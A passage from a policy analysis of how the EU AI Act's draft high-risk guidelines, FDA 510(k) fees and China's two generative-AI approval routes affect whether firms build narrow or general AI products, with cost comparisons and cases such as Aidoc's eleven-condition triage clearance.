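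### The final version and the objections

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, market surveillance authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need to document its reasons. The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September the text was still a draft, and companies were still trying to change it.

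The software industry association BSA made the most direct criticism. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act's Risk-Based Approach* (2026) argues that paragraph 12 replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability. Because a general-purpose system can serve many purposes and no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use, BSA concludes that almost any such system would be high-risk. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses.

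In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, Dantas calls this argument a straw man. He wrote as a member of the AI Act Advisory Forum, a group of about 180 that advises the Commission's AI Office. Paragraph 12 does not classify a system as high-risk merely because it is capable, and a provider can avoid the classification by genuinely excluding the high-risk uses. He argues that developers cannot claim to be unable to exclude a use, because they have already trained their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons. He gives a provider three honest options: meet the duties for the high-risk parts, meet them for the whole system, or build a version that excludes the high-risk uses.

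Dantas reads the text correctly. Paragraph 12 calls for documents that consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, whereas BSA writes as though a provider had to prevent every such use. Deleting the disputed sentence would also leave the main rule in place, because a system presented as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, would still be high-risk.

His comparison with weapons is less convincing. A developer can often recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from its wording. A request to compare a CV with a job advertisement is harder to classify, because under the draft the task is high-risk when a recruiter uses it to select candidates but not when an applicant uses it to improve his own CV. Refusing all such requests would also block applicants, and refusing only recruiters would require identifying who is asking. A provider can therefore exclude the high-risk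 use in its documents much more easily than it can train a model to refuse it.

BSA also has a point about foreseeability. Under the Act, a reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition a use outside the intended purpose. Paragraph 10 of the draft repeats this, but paragraph 12 treats foreseeable uses as a sign of what the provider intended. DIHK, which represents the German chambers of commerce, has asked the Commission to separate the two more clearly.

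BSA also fears that the maker of a low-risk component could acquire high-risk duties because a customer built the component into a hiring tool. Paragraph 75 can be read as classifying only the combined tool, which would leave the component's maker without those duties. But paragraph 90 denies the exemption to a system that "forms part of a complex system" of this kind, regardless of who combined the parts. The final version needs to settle whether the component's maker has high-risk duties in this case. If component makers might owe duties for what customers do with their products, they have a reason to sell only complete products whose use they control.

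The digital rights group CDT Europe, by contrast, finds several of the exclusions too generous, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The group wants more attention to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they formally make the decision.

### The exemption for narrow tasks

Other parts of the Act directly favour narrow tools. The exemption that our firm might seek for its exam scorer, in Article 6(3), requires a system to meet any one of four conditions:

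- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

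A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's performance, reliability, behaviour or similar traits. A provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to approve the output. The Commission intends to read all the conditions narrowly. For example, a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for an assessor goes beyond a procedural task.

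A provider that claims the exemption avoids the high-risk duties. Under the draft, it must still document why the exemption applies and register the system in the EU database. Authorities can check the claim later and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties. Claiming the exemption should usually cost much less than S + U, so a provider saves money by keeping a tool narrow enough to meet one of the four conditions.

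The draft's examples for schools show how narrow such a tool has to be. A program is exempt if it averages a pupil's existing marks or checks a teacher's draft exam for ambiguous wording. A program that flags sudden changes in how a teacher grades is also exempt if a person reviews what it finds. Our firm's narrower exam tool should therefore qualify if it does not profile pupils or teachers.

A product can also easily lose the exemption if its provider adds features. In one of the Commission's examples, a program that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter gives it the tasks and required qualifications. It becomes high-risk if the provider adds a function that compares candidates' CVs with the description and recommends the suitable ones, or if the program works out the required qualifications itself from a rough outline of the job.

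### Duties on the model

The duties on general-purpose models also make generality more expensive, but for a different company, the model's provider. Article 53 applies to every provider of such a model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

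Part of the work under Article 55 is organisational. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers Commitment 8 of the code, which requires a developer to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These are mostly firm-level costs, because a developer that has set up this structure for one large model can reuse much of it for the next.

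The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, estimated in 2023 that the duties on models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the investment in a model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million on an investment of €100 million. The estimate is based on a draft of the Act and predates the final duties and the Code of Practice. Even so, it would have to be more than ten times too low to approach the 17 per cent of development spending that Renda and colleagues forecast for high-risk systems. The first percentage is a share of the investment in a model and the second a share of spending on a particular application, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain.

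These duties hardly matter for our firm, which pays for them only through the price of the model it buys, whether it sells ten narrow tools or one assistant on top of that model. They could affect a company choosing between a general-purpose model and a small specialised one that only scores exams, because the specialised model would avoid Article 53 altogether. But the duties cost around 1 per cent of investment, so they are unlikely to determine which model the company chooses.

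### When the customer becomes the provider

Since the duties on models are so much lighter than those on high-risk systems, it matters a great deal who has to meet the latter when a customer turns a general product to a sensitive use. Article 25 deals with this. A company or public body takes on the provider's duties in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
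- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose a school buys a general-purpose assistant and uses it to score exams that count towards final grades. The table shows who would have the provider's duties under Article 25, read together with paragraph 12 of the draft.

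| How the seller presents the assistant | Is it high-risk when sold? | Who owes the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| For many tasks, including exam scoring | Yes | The seller |
| For any task, with no exclusions | Yes, under paragraph 12 | The seller |
| Exam scoring excluded in the terms but shown in the advertising | Yes, under paragraph 12 | The seller |
| Exam scoring and other listed uses excluded in all materials | No | The school, if it has changed the intended purpose |

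In the last row, the school would need a quality management system, a technical file and a conformity assessment, as if it had developed the product. The seller of a dedicated exam scorer can spread the cost of meeting these requirements over a thousand schools, but this school would have to pay all of it. A school that knows the law should prefer the dedicated tool, even at a higher price, because the seller has already done the compliance work. Article 25 limits the savings from buying general products because it can shift the costs their sellers avoid to customers who are much less able to pay them.

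Whether a school that uses a general-purpose assistant for grading takes on the provider's duties depends on what counts as changing the intended purpose. If the school writes its own grading instructions, connects the assistant to its records and tells staff to use it for marking, it seems fairly clear that the school has changed the purpose. It is less clear when a teacher types "grade this" into an unmodified product. DLA Piper writes only that the user "may" assume the provider's duties. CDT Europe has asked the Commission to specify when this happens, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

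If the Commission decides that ordinary use does not change a product's legal status, a thousand schools could score exams with an assistant whose terms exclude that use, and nobody would have the provider's duties. The prediction by Yew and colleagues would then come true in a weaker form. Sellers could not openly market exam scoring without contradicting their own exclusions, but teachers would soon find out that the assistant works for that purpose.

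### Three recruitment tools and one assistant

Suppose our firm sells three products to HR departments. A CV ranker scores applicants for a vacancy and lists the best candidates. A CV-sorting tool extracts names, degrees and previous jobs from applications and files them in a database that recruiters can search. It does not evaluate applicants, unlike the CV-sorting software the Commission usually cites as an example of high-risk AI. A chatbot answers employees' questions about the staff handbook.

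The draft includes an example close to each of the three systems. The ranker is high-risk, even if a recruiter can override it, because its scores are a main input to the decision. It also profiles applicants, so it does not qualify for the Article 6(3) exemption. The CV-sorting tool is exempt as long as it only organises information. The chatbot resembles the draft's example of a system that helps new employees with company policies and training schedules. That system falls outside the recruitment category because the hiring is already over.

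| Function | Sold separately | Sold separately, but connected | One assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| CV-sorting tool | Exempt | High-risk if its output feeds the ranking | High-risk if its output feeds the ranking |
| Handbook chatbot | Outside the category | Outside the category | Probably under the high-risk duties |

The CV-sorting tool can lose its exemption even before it is merged with the ranker, although merging them makes their connection harder to deny. If the ranker uses the database that the tool fills, an error in extracting a degree can move an applicant down the list, and the draft treats the two as one system.

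The chatbot is a closer case, because it contributes nothing to hiring. Under paragraph 76, a function is out of scope if it is genuinely separable, does not contribute to a high-risk purpose and has been put into service independently of the high-risk system. It is hard to show that a chatbot inside the same assistant meets the last condition. The firm could argue that the chatbot is a separate system behind a shared login, and might succeed if it can run without the rest. The argument is much weaker if the assistant uses one model, one set of instructions and one memory for all three jobs. There is also a practical reason for caution in that case, because an employee might ask the chatbot about long-term sick leave and later apply for an internal vacancy, and someone has to check that the ranker never sees the question.

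The break-even condition, (n − 1)S > g(n), gives the effect on cost if n counts only the tools that would be high-risk by themselves. Here n is one, so merging saves no S. If the firm keeps the tools separate, it owes F + S + U for the ranker, plus a short exemption file for the CV-sorting tool. If it merges them into the assistant, it could owe as much as F + S + 3U + g(3). At BSI's rate, the three days of review for the ranker cost €13,068. If the other two functions add a day each, the five days for the assistant cost €21,780. The firm would most likely assess itself and pay less in both cases, but it would still have more to assess after merging.

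The chatbot would also become more expensive to maintain. The firm can rewrite a separate chatbot whenever the handbook changes, but if the chatbot is part of the assistant, a significant rewrite might require a new conformity assessment.

It would be cheaper for the firm to keep the ranker as a narrow product, disconnected from the CV-sorting tool. The firm could then merge the chatbot with its spelling checker, meeting scheduler and other harmless tools. The result would be a general-purpose product, and paragraph 12 would apply. To keep it out of the high-risk category, the firm would have to exclude hiring and the other listed uses throughout its documents, and its salespeople would have to stop telling customers that the product can do anything.

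## Medical software in the United States

The EU's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027, so their effect on product design cannot be observed yet. The United States offers something closer to a direct test, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged makers of medical devices a fee for most applications to sell one since October 2002. The agency treats software that analyses medical images as a device. The radiologists' society RSNA (2026) said in a letter to the FDA that over 1,000 AI algorithms had FDA clearance, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. If a charge per system makes firms merge narrow tools, radiology firms should have been merging theirs for years.

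### One fee per submission

Most radiology software reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance. The firm submits evidence that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The firm may not sell the product until the FDA agrees (Federal Register, 2025). A new kind of product with no suitable predicate usually needs a "De Novo" request instead.

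The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists a standard 510(k) fee of $28,653 for fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), up from $26,067 a year earlier. Small businesses pay $7,163. A De Novo request costs $191,020. Most firms also pay $13,785 a year to register each establishment, however many devices it makes.

The FDA charges the same 510(k) fee for each submission whether the software looks for one disease or eleven, so the fee is almost purely a per-system cost, S, if each submission counts as one system. At the standard rate, eleven separate submissions would cost $315,183, and a single submission covering all eleven diseases would cost $286,530 less.

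### When several uses may share a submission

A flat fee gives firms a reason to put as much as they can into each submission. The FDA's *Bundling Multiple Devices or Multiple Indications in a Single Submission* (2007), which is non-binding guidance, limits this. Several devices, or several uses of one device, may share a submission if reviewers can assess them efficiently in one review. The reviewers consider whether the supporting data are similar, whether one review division can handle most of the review, and whether the devices or uses resemble each other.

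A firm can therefore submit catheters of several sizes together, or a test panel for flu and another respiratory virus. It cannot combine a blood test and a breath test for the same stomach bacterium, because the two need different data. A firm should consider a separate submission for a use that the FDA has not cleared before, since that use will probably need clinical data and a longer review. It should also submit uses in different medical specialties separately if different FDA divisions would have to review them.

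Before 2002, the FDA cared about bundling mainly because the slowest item in a submission determined how long the whole review took. The fees added two concerns. The FDA had promised Congress faster reviews, which badly chosen bundles could delay, and it depended on the fee income. If firms bundle products that should be submitted separately, the agency collects less and may have to raise later fees for everyone. One firm's saving can therefore increase S for its competitors, which gives them more reason to bundle.

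Under the guidance, firms should not combine products to avoid fees, and FDA staff should not split off a use to collect another fee. If a use doesn't belong in a submission, the agency puts the whole submission on hold until the firm withdraws that use or moves it to a separate submission. The hold stays in place during any appeal.

These rules make the fee a weaker motive for merging. They let a firm save S mainly where its products already share evidence, so the firms best able to bundle would save on testing anyway. The FDA also accepted bundled submissions before it charged any fee, so some bundling would happen without one.

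### Eleven findings in one submission

Aidoc, a company based in Tel Aviv, sells triage software, which checks CT scans as they arrive and alerts hospital staff to the urgent ones. The software doesn't make a diagnosis, and a radiologist still reads every scan. In a 2025 announcement, Aidoc said it had 18 FDA clearances and that its earlier progress had come one condition at a time.

A typical example is the tool for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. The FDA cleared the tool in May 2025 (K251406). Aidoc tested it on 509 cases from five US sites. It flagged 92.7 per cent of the scans that showed a tear (sensitivity) and correctly left 92.8 per cent of the others unflagged (specificity). The goal for each measure was 80 per cent.

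On 7 January 2026 Aidoc received a much broader clearance, K252970. According to the summary that the FDA (2026) attached to its letter, the software checks scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis for eleven conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidneys. Its algorithms come from one foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt, or fine-tune, to particular tasks. Aidoc locked the algorithms, so they do not keep learning after clearance.

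Aidoc tested the software on each of the eleven conditions separately, using 280 scans from six US sites. About half the scans in each set showed the condition, and three senior radiologists determined the correct answers. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a random scan with the condition a higher score than a random scan without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The goal for every condition was an AUC above 0.95 and sensitivity and specificity above 80 per cent.

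All eleven passed. The AUC ranged from 0.974 for small bowel obstruction to 1.000 (rounded) for spleen injury. Sensitivity was lowest for kidney stones that block the urinary tract, at 94 per cent, and specificity was lowest for abscesses, at 95.7 per cent.

Merging therefore made the tests cheaper to run but did not remove any of them. Eleven separate sets of 280 scans would total 3,080, but Aidoc needed only 1,769 different scans, 43 per cent fewer, because one scan could serve in the tests for several conditions. In the earlier cost model, merging leaves per-use costs, U, unchanged. Here the uses overlap enough for a firm to save some of U as well.

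The published summary includes no check of how the eleven purposes affect each other, which is the work g(n) represents. An obvious check would be to measure the false-alarm rate for a whole scan, since the software has eleven chances to be wrong about a patient with none of the eleven conditions. If the errors were independent, the published specificities imply that about 24 per cent of such scans would trigger at least one false alert. The true rate is probably lower, because errors tend to fall on the same difficult scans. Eleven separate tools with the same accuracy would produce just as many false alerts, but a reviewer who assessed the tools one at a time would have no reason to calculate the combined rate.

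Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, made a similar point in the company's announcement of the submission: "Accuracy that works for one finding won't hold for many."

### Later clearances and other firms

Aidoc's next submissions were narrower. In March 2026 the FDA cleared its software for four conditions, including a collapsed lung and a dislocated or broken shoulder. In May the FDA (2026) cleared a tool that detects only blocked blood vessels in the brain. It used the same algorithm as an older Aidoc product, and the company filed again only to add a second scanning method.

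| Clearance | Conditions | Test scans | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K251406, May 2025 | 1 | 509 | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| K252970, January 2026 | 11 | 280 each, 1,769 in all | 94.0–99.3% | 95.7–99.3% |
| K253578, March 2026 | 4 | 280 each, 772 in all | 94.8–97.8% | 95.9–99.3% |
| K261317, May 2026 | 1 | Not stated | 81.4% | 85.5% |

A company that had a foundation model and a clearance covering eleven conditions went back to a single-condition submission four months later because that suited the change it wanted to make.

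The January summary also describes the aortic dissection tool as fine-tuned from a foundation model. So Aidoc was already using a broad model when it was still filing for one condition at a time, and the fee had not stopped it from building narrow products on that model.

Submissions also don't always correspond one-to-one with products. Aidoc's product page presents 14 conditions as a single triage product. That product relies on at least two clearances, because it combines the eleven new conditions with three that Aidoc had cleared earlier.

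Other firms combine some uses or products under one clearance and obtain separate clearances for others. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), Harrison.ai, which makes software for chest X-rays and brain scans, reports nine clearances that cover 13 uses. The FDA's list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes a product from the French firm AZmed for two chest conditions, collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. It also includes ten Samsung Medison ultrasound machines under one clearance number. But the dental AI firm Pearl obtained five separate clearances between April and June 2025 for products in its "Second Opinion" range, including one for children's teeth and one for 3D images.

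No one can yet read a trend from that list, because it doesn't record how many conditions each device covers. The FDA plans to look for ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, which would help. There is no sign that total submissions have collapsed. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025. Some merging could still have occurred, since new firms and new products could have replaced the submissions it removed.

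### What caused the bundling

The fee already applied when Aidoc was filing for one condition at a time, so the fee alone cannot explain why the company changed its approach in 2025. By then, Aidoc had a model that could handle many conditions, and in September 2025 the FDA gave the planned product Breakthrough Device Designation, a status for promising devices that address serious illness. Aidoc says the designation allowed reviewers to consider ten or more conditions in parallel within one submission.

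The fee is also small compared with the company's other costs. Aidoc says it has committed more than $150 million to developing and deploying the foundation model. At the 2027 rate, ten saved fees equal about 0.2 per cent of that amount.

Neither Aidoc nor the FDA has published the cost of the tests. If all three radiologists read every scan, testing one condition took 840 readings, and the standard fee works out at $34 per reading. A senior radiologist's time almost certainly costs more than that, in which case the readings alone cost more than the fee, even without the cost of collecting the scans.

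Aidoc may have saved more by sharing scans than by sharing fees. Testing the conditions together meant it needed 1,311 fewer scans. If obtaining each scan and having three radiologists label it would have cost more than $219, the saving on scans exceeds the $286,530 saved on fees. Aidoc could have made some of the saving on scans without a merged submission, by running one study and dividing the results among eleven submissions. It would then have had to prepare and defend all eleven, and those staff costs belong in S along with the fee.

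Aidoc gives clinical reasons for covering many conditions with one tool. Emergency departments are crowded, staff usually read scans in the order they arrive, and such a tool can move an urgent case forward even if nobody suspected the condition. The company also reports about a tenth as many false alerts as the best single-condition products. In the FDA summaries, the improvement over Aidoc's earlier tool is smaller. The aortic dissection tool wrongly flagged 7.2 per cent of scans without a tear, while the average for the eleven new conditions is 2.4 per cent. The comparison is rough because the conditions differ.

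There is also a commercial reason. The eleven-condition product is easier to sell because Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, will pay hospitals extra for using it with eligible inpatients. The payment can reach $137.53 per case in fiscal 2027, according to ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*, and AuntMinnie's *CMS approves Medicare add-on payment for Aidoc CT triage AI* reports that eligibility lasts three years. At the maximum rate, 2,084 cases bring hospitals as much money as Aidoc saved in fees. That is about 14 cases for each of the more than 150 US health systems that run the company's software.

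None of Aidoc's announcements mentions the fee. This is only weak evidence that the fee didn't matter, since a company would be unlikely to advertise that it had avoided one, but the fee is also too small to be a likely cause of the bundling. It probably made bundling slightly more attractive to a firm that had better reasons to do it.

### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Harrison.ai asked the FDA to stop reviewing each new product from experienced firms. Under the proposal, described in a Federal Register notice, a firm with one clearance for radiology triage software could have sold further triage software without a new submission. A similar rule would have covered software that detects or diagnoses disease. In return, firms would have had to monitor their products after sale, train users and meet transparency requirements.

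If the FDA had agreed, its review would have become largely a firm-level cost, which gives a firm no reason to merge its tools into one. A company could have added an appendicitis tool and a kidney stone tool separately and paid no fee for either.

The FDA refused the exemption on 1 April 2026. According to Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, it argued that an exemption would not be in the public interest and that the law did not permit one. Carey reports the agency's reasoning that a firm's expertise, its way of collecting representative data and its method for establishing the correct answer may not carry over from one condition to another. The agency also reasoned that it cannot assume a firm that once produced good evidence will follow the same process next time.

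RSNA, which opposed the petition, argued that each new use of a model can fail in its own way and that only dedicated testing will reveal how. In its example, a model that works well on mammograms may not work as well for finding lung nodules, because the patients, images and sources of error differ. It also noted that such failures can go unnoticed, since a missed finding looks the same as a normal scan until the patient gets worse.

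To support its case, the FDA reported that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) submission that it later cleared under one product code for this type of software. Each hold was partly due to problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the firms already had clearances for similar products, so the FDA concluded that a previous clearance does not guarantee competence. Harrison.ai concluded instead that requirements nobody meets at the first attempt should be reconsidered.

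The figure can't show whether experience helps, because experienced firms and beginners have the same record if every submission goes on hold. A better comparison would be how many problems reviewers found in each group's submissions, or how long each group took to fix them.

The refusal keeps U high, whoever is right about the standard. If each condition needs its own experts, data and reference answers, most of the cost of compliance grows with the number of conditions. The fee for a product covering 100 conditions would still be $28,653, but Aidoc's test design would require 28,000 individual scan checks. Many scans could be used more than once.

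Costs of this kind push firms towards narrower products. Harrison.ai says that firms remove findings from their products in response to FDA feedback, and that the agency does not track this. It also says that radiologists in Sydney and London have AI tools that can detect hundreds of findings across chest X-rays and other scans, while those in Chicago and Houston work without them. The company has an interest in blaming the rules, and some of the missing findings might fail a US test for good reason. Even so, a theory based only on per-system fees would predict broader products, not narrower ones.

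The type of study required also affects the cost. Aidoc's triage software needed only standalone tests, which measure how well the software reads scans but not its effect on doctors. Harrison.ai wants the FDA to accept such tests in place of studies in which several radiologists read many cases with and without the software. It calls those studies costly but gives no figure. Accepting standalone tests instead would lower U and make broad products cheaper.

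The FDA suggested a smaller remedy, the predetermined change control plan. A firm describes future updates in its original submission and can make them without filing again once the FDA has accepted the plan. This would lower the cost of redesigning both narrow and broad products. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but replied that such plans do not change the standard of evidence for a broad product.

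### Chatbots with no stated medical purpose

These costs fall only on software offered for a medical purpose. US law defines a device by its intended use, which the FDA judges mainly from the seller's claims. The device rules will generally not apply to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, even though it can suggest a diagnosis or comment on a scan that a patient uploads. US rules also have no presumption like the one in paragraph 12 of the EU's draft guidelines, under which a provider that excludes no uses may become subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

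In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether two popular language models could be led to give the kind of clinical advice that would make software a medical device. Both readily gave such advice in a range of scenarios. The study did not measure how often doctors or patients obtain it in practice. Current models are considerably more capable, so their ability to give such advice is no longer in doubt.

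A 2016 law also exempts some openly medical software. Decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a device if it meets certain conditions. For instance, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA used to treat software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a choice of options, as a device, but it relaxed this position around the start of 2026. According to press coverage quoted by the blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), such products can now avoid review if they meet the other conditions, and the change seems to allow unreviewed generative AI for tasks such as summarising a radiologist's findings.

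The exemption depends partly on the software's input. Aidoc's product needs clearance because it analyses the scan itself. Software that summarises the radiologist's written report may not need clearance, even if a mistake in the summary does as much harm as a missed alert. The exemption therefore favours language models, which are good at working with text, over specialised image software.

The FDA's relaxed position does not favour general products over narrow ones, and it has probably reduced the regulatory advantage of general chatbots among health professionals. A small firm can now sell doctors a tool that recommends a single antibiotic, and if the tool meets the other conditions, it needs no more FDA review than a general chatbot does.

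The FDA's policy on wellness software, also revised at the start of 2026, is similar. It covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle, such as a sleep or diet coach, as long as the seller does not claim that they diagnose or treat a disease. Here too, a narrow product can qualify as easily as a general one.

The advantage of general chatbots is largest when patients ask about their own symptoms. The decision-support exemption covers only software for professionals, and a product that tells patients which disease they may have is not a wellness product. A firm that sells a dedicated symptom checker may therefore need a quality system, evidence for each condition, and either a 510(k) clearance or, if the checker has no predicate, a $191,020 De Novo request. A general chatbot can answer the same question without any of these. Its developer avoids F, S and U, whereas Aidoc's merged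 submission saved mainly S and part of U.

For medical advice to patients, this gap gives developers a far stronger reason to offer general products than the submission fee does. Its effect on patients is harder to establish. Many already have a chatbot on their phone and would ask it about a rash regardless of what the FDA charges makers of skin apps. The gap changes which tools these patients use only if it keeps better or cheaper dedicated tools off the market, and no one has measured how many it keeps off.

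The relaxed policy on decision support makes it possible to test whether device rules were holding back narrow tools for doctors. If they were, firms should launch more text-based tools now that they can avoid review, and some doctors should switch to these from general chatbots. If doctors keep using the general products, they probably chose them mainly for convenience or quality.

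## China's two registration routes for generative AI

In China, the amount of work that approval takes depends on who runs the model, whereas the FDA charges the same fee for a 510(k) submission whoever developed the model inside the product. A company that offers the public a generative AI service on a model it developed, adapted or runs itself has to pass a full review by the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose product only calls an approved model can reuse that model's approval and needs only a lighter, local one. If the work of getting approval influences design, we would expect Chinese firms to build on approved models instead of running their own.

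This prediction is about buying a model, not merging tools. Ten narrow apps that call the same general-purpose model add to supplier concentration (the dependence of many products on a few developers), even though the apps remain separate and narrow.

Both routes come from the CAC's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but exempt organisations that use generative AI only internally. Covered services must get approval if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Local offices seem to interpret this condition broadly, since they have registered a dictionary and a ride-hailing company's customer-service bot.

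### What each route requires

The more demanding route is called filing (*bei'an*). The Guangzhou industry and information technology bureau's *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration* sets out the steps. A company gets the form from its provincial CAC office, assesses its own model and submits a safety assessment report. It also submits the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Finally, the company provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so that officials can see what the model produces without those filters.

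The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company makes changes and resubmits. If it passes, the office forwards the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at this stage has to start over.

To file a model, a company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor. It also needs 500 prompts that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, to catch models that refuse too much. On these figures, a model that only scores exams needs as many test questions as one with fifty uses. The cost of filing therefore depends little on the number of uses, which favours general-purpose models.

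The lighter route is registration (*dengji*), which the local CAC office handles. Under the Guangzhou guide, applicants submit much the same documents but no safety assessment report. According to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), the applicant proves that the underlying model is already on file, explains what the app does with users' data, and demonstrates its own content filters, complaints procedure and labels for AI-generated content. Sabio, who works for a consultancy that sells help with both routes, adds that officials may test the app but generally don't re-examine how the model was trained. He also notes that each province has its own checklist.

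Products on either route may also need a separate filing for their algorithms, a combination the law firm Fangda Partners calls "dual filing" in Yin, Deng and colleagues' *China Trends and Developments* (2026). The extra filing therefore gives companies little reason to prefer one route over the other.

Registration reduces paperwork more than it reduces review time. In *China's AI Landscape*, which analyses more than 6,000 official records up to November 2025, Qian estimates that review takes two to three months for products that deploy an existing model and two to five months for models that a company has developed. Sabio gives "several weeks to several months" for registration. By Qian's estimates, a firm that deploys an existing model instead of developing its own might launch up to three months earlier, or no earlier.

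### The price of fine-tuning

The route depends mainly on whether the company has changed the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A firm can write its own instructions for a filed model, build an interface around it and often let it search the firm's documents, and still qualify for registration. If it fine-tunes the model on its own examples, it will most likely need a full filing, according to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026).

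Suppose our firm wants to offer its exam scorer to the Chinese public. It could write detailed marking instructions for another company's filed general-purpose model and register the app. Or it could fine-tune a small model on thousands of marked papers. That model would only score exams, and might score them more accurately, but it would have to go through the full review. In the EU, a small specialised model is not subject to the duties on general-purpose models. China's division between the two routes therefore penalises specialised models more directly than anything in the EU or US rules.

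Which route applies is less clear when a firm runs an unmodified open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Sabio writes that running it independently for public use requires a full filing. Qian groups such products with those that call a model over the internet. The CAC's definition of registration covers apps that directly call a filed model through an API (a connection between programs) or "other means", which could support either reading.

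### Filings against registrations

The CAC publishes running totals for both routes. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filings and 105 registrations at the end of 2024. A year later there were 748 filings and 435 registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Sabio reports 988 and 598 at the end of June 2026. The CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026) gives the latest totals, 1,245 and 955 as of 31 October. The table shows the additions in each period.

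| Period | New filings | New registrations | Registrations as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 43% |
| January–June 2026 | 240 | 163 | 40% |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 52% |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 63% |

Until the middle of 2026, the figures went against the prediction. More firms were taking the heavier route than the lighter one, registration, and the lighter route's share was slightly lower than the year before. Registrations then moved ahead, and over the ten months to October they outnumber additions through the heavier route by 520 to 497. The shares vary a good deal from one two-month period to the next. Registrations made up almost half of the additions in January and February (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026), but their share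 fell in the spring.

New approvals are a better measure than growth rates because the prediction concerns which route firms choose. Growth rates appear more favorable to the prediction, since registrations roughly quadrupled in 2025 while filings grew about two and a half times, but registrations started from a much smaller base.

Even a lasting lead for registrations would be weak evidence. One filed model can serve any number of apps, so registered apps should outnumber filed models many times over even if approval cost nothing. But China has fewer than one registered app per filed service, which would be strange if the full review were a serious deterrent. The comparison is inexact because a filed service is often a finished product as well as a model others can use.

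Data on firms that changed route would be more informative than the totals. If a company withdrew its own filed model and registered a replacement that calls another company's model, cost would at least be a plausible reason for the switch.

### The surge in late 2026

Much of the recent surge may come from enforcement. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, with failure to file or register among its targets. By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products for violations of all kinds, and Huawei had added a check on filings to its app store, according to Xinhua's *CAC Pushes Ahead with First Phase of Campaign Against Misuse of AI Applications* (2026). A developer that had been calling a filed model for a year without registering, and registered in October to stay in the app store, would add one to the count without changing its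 product. The timing fits, since registration can take several months. The campaign also covers unfiled models, but filings rose only slightly over the same period, perhaps because most model developers had already filed.

The surge is also concentrated in Beijing. The city announced 51 new registrations on 18 September (Jiemian, *Beijing Adds 51 Registered Generative AI Services*, 2026) and 106 more on 19 November (Yicai, *Beijing Adds 106 Registered Generative AI Services*, 2026). If all of these belong in the national total for September and October, Beijing supplied 157 of the 224, though some of the November batch may have come too late to count.

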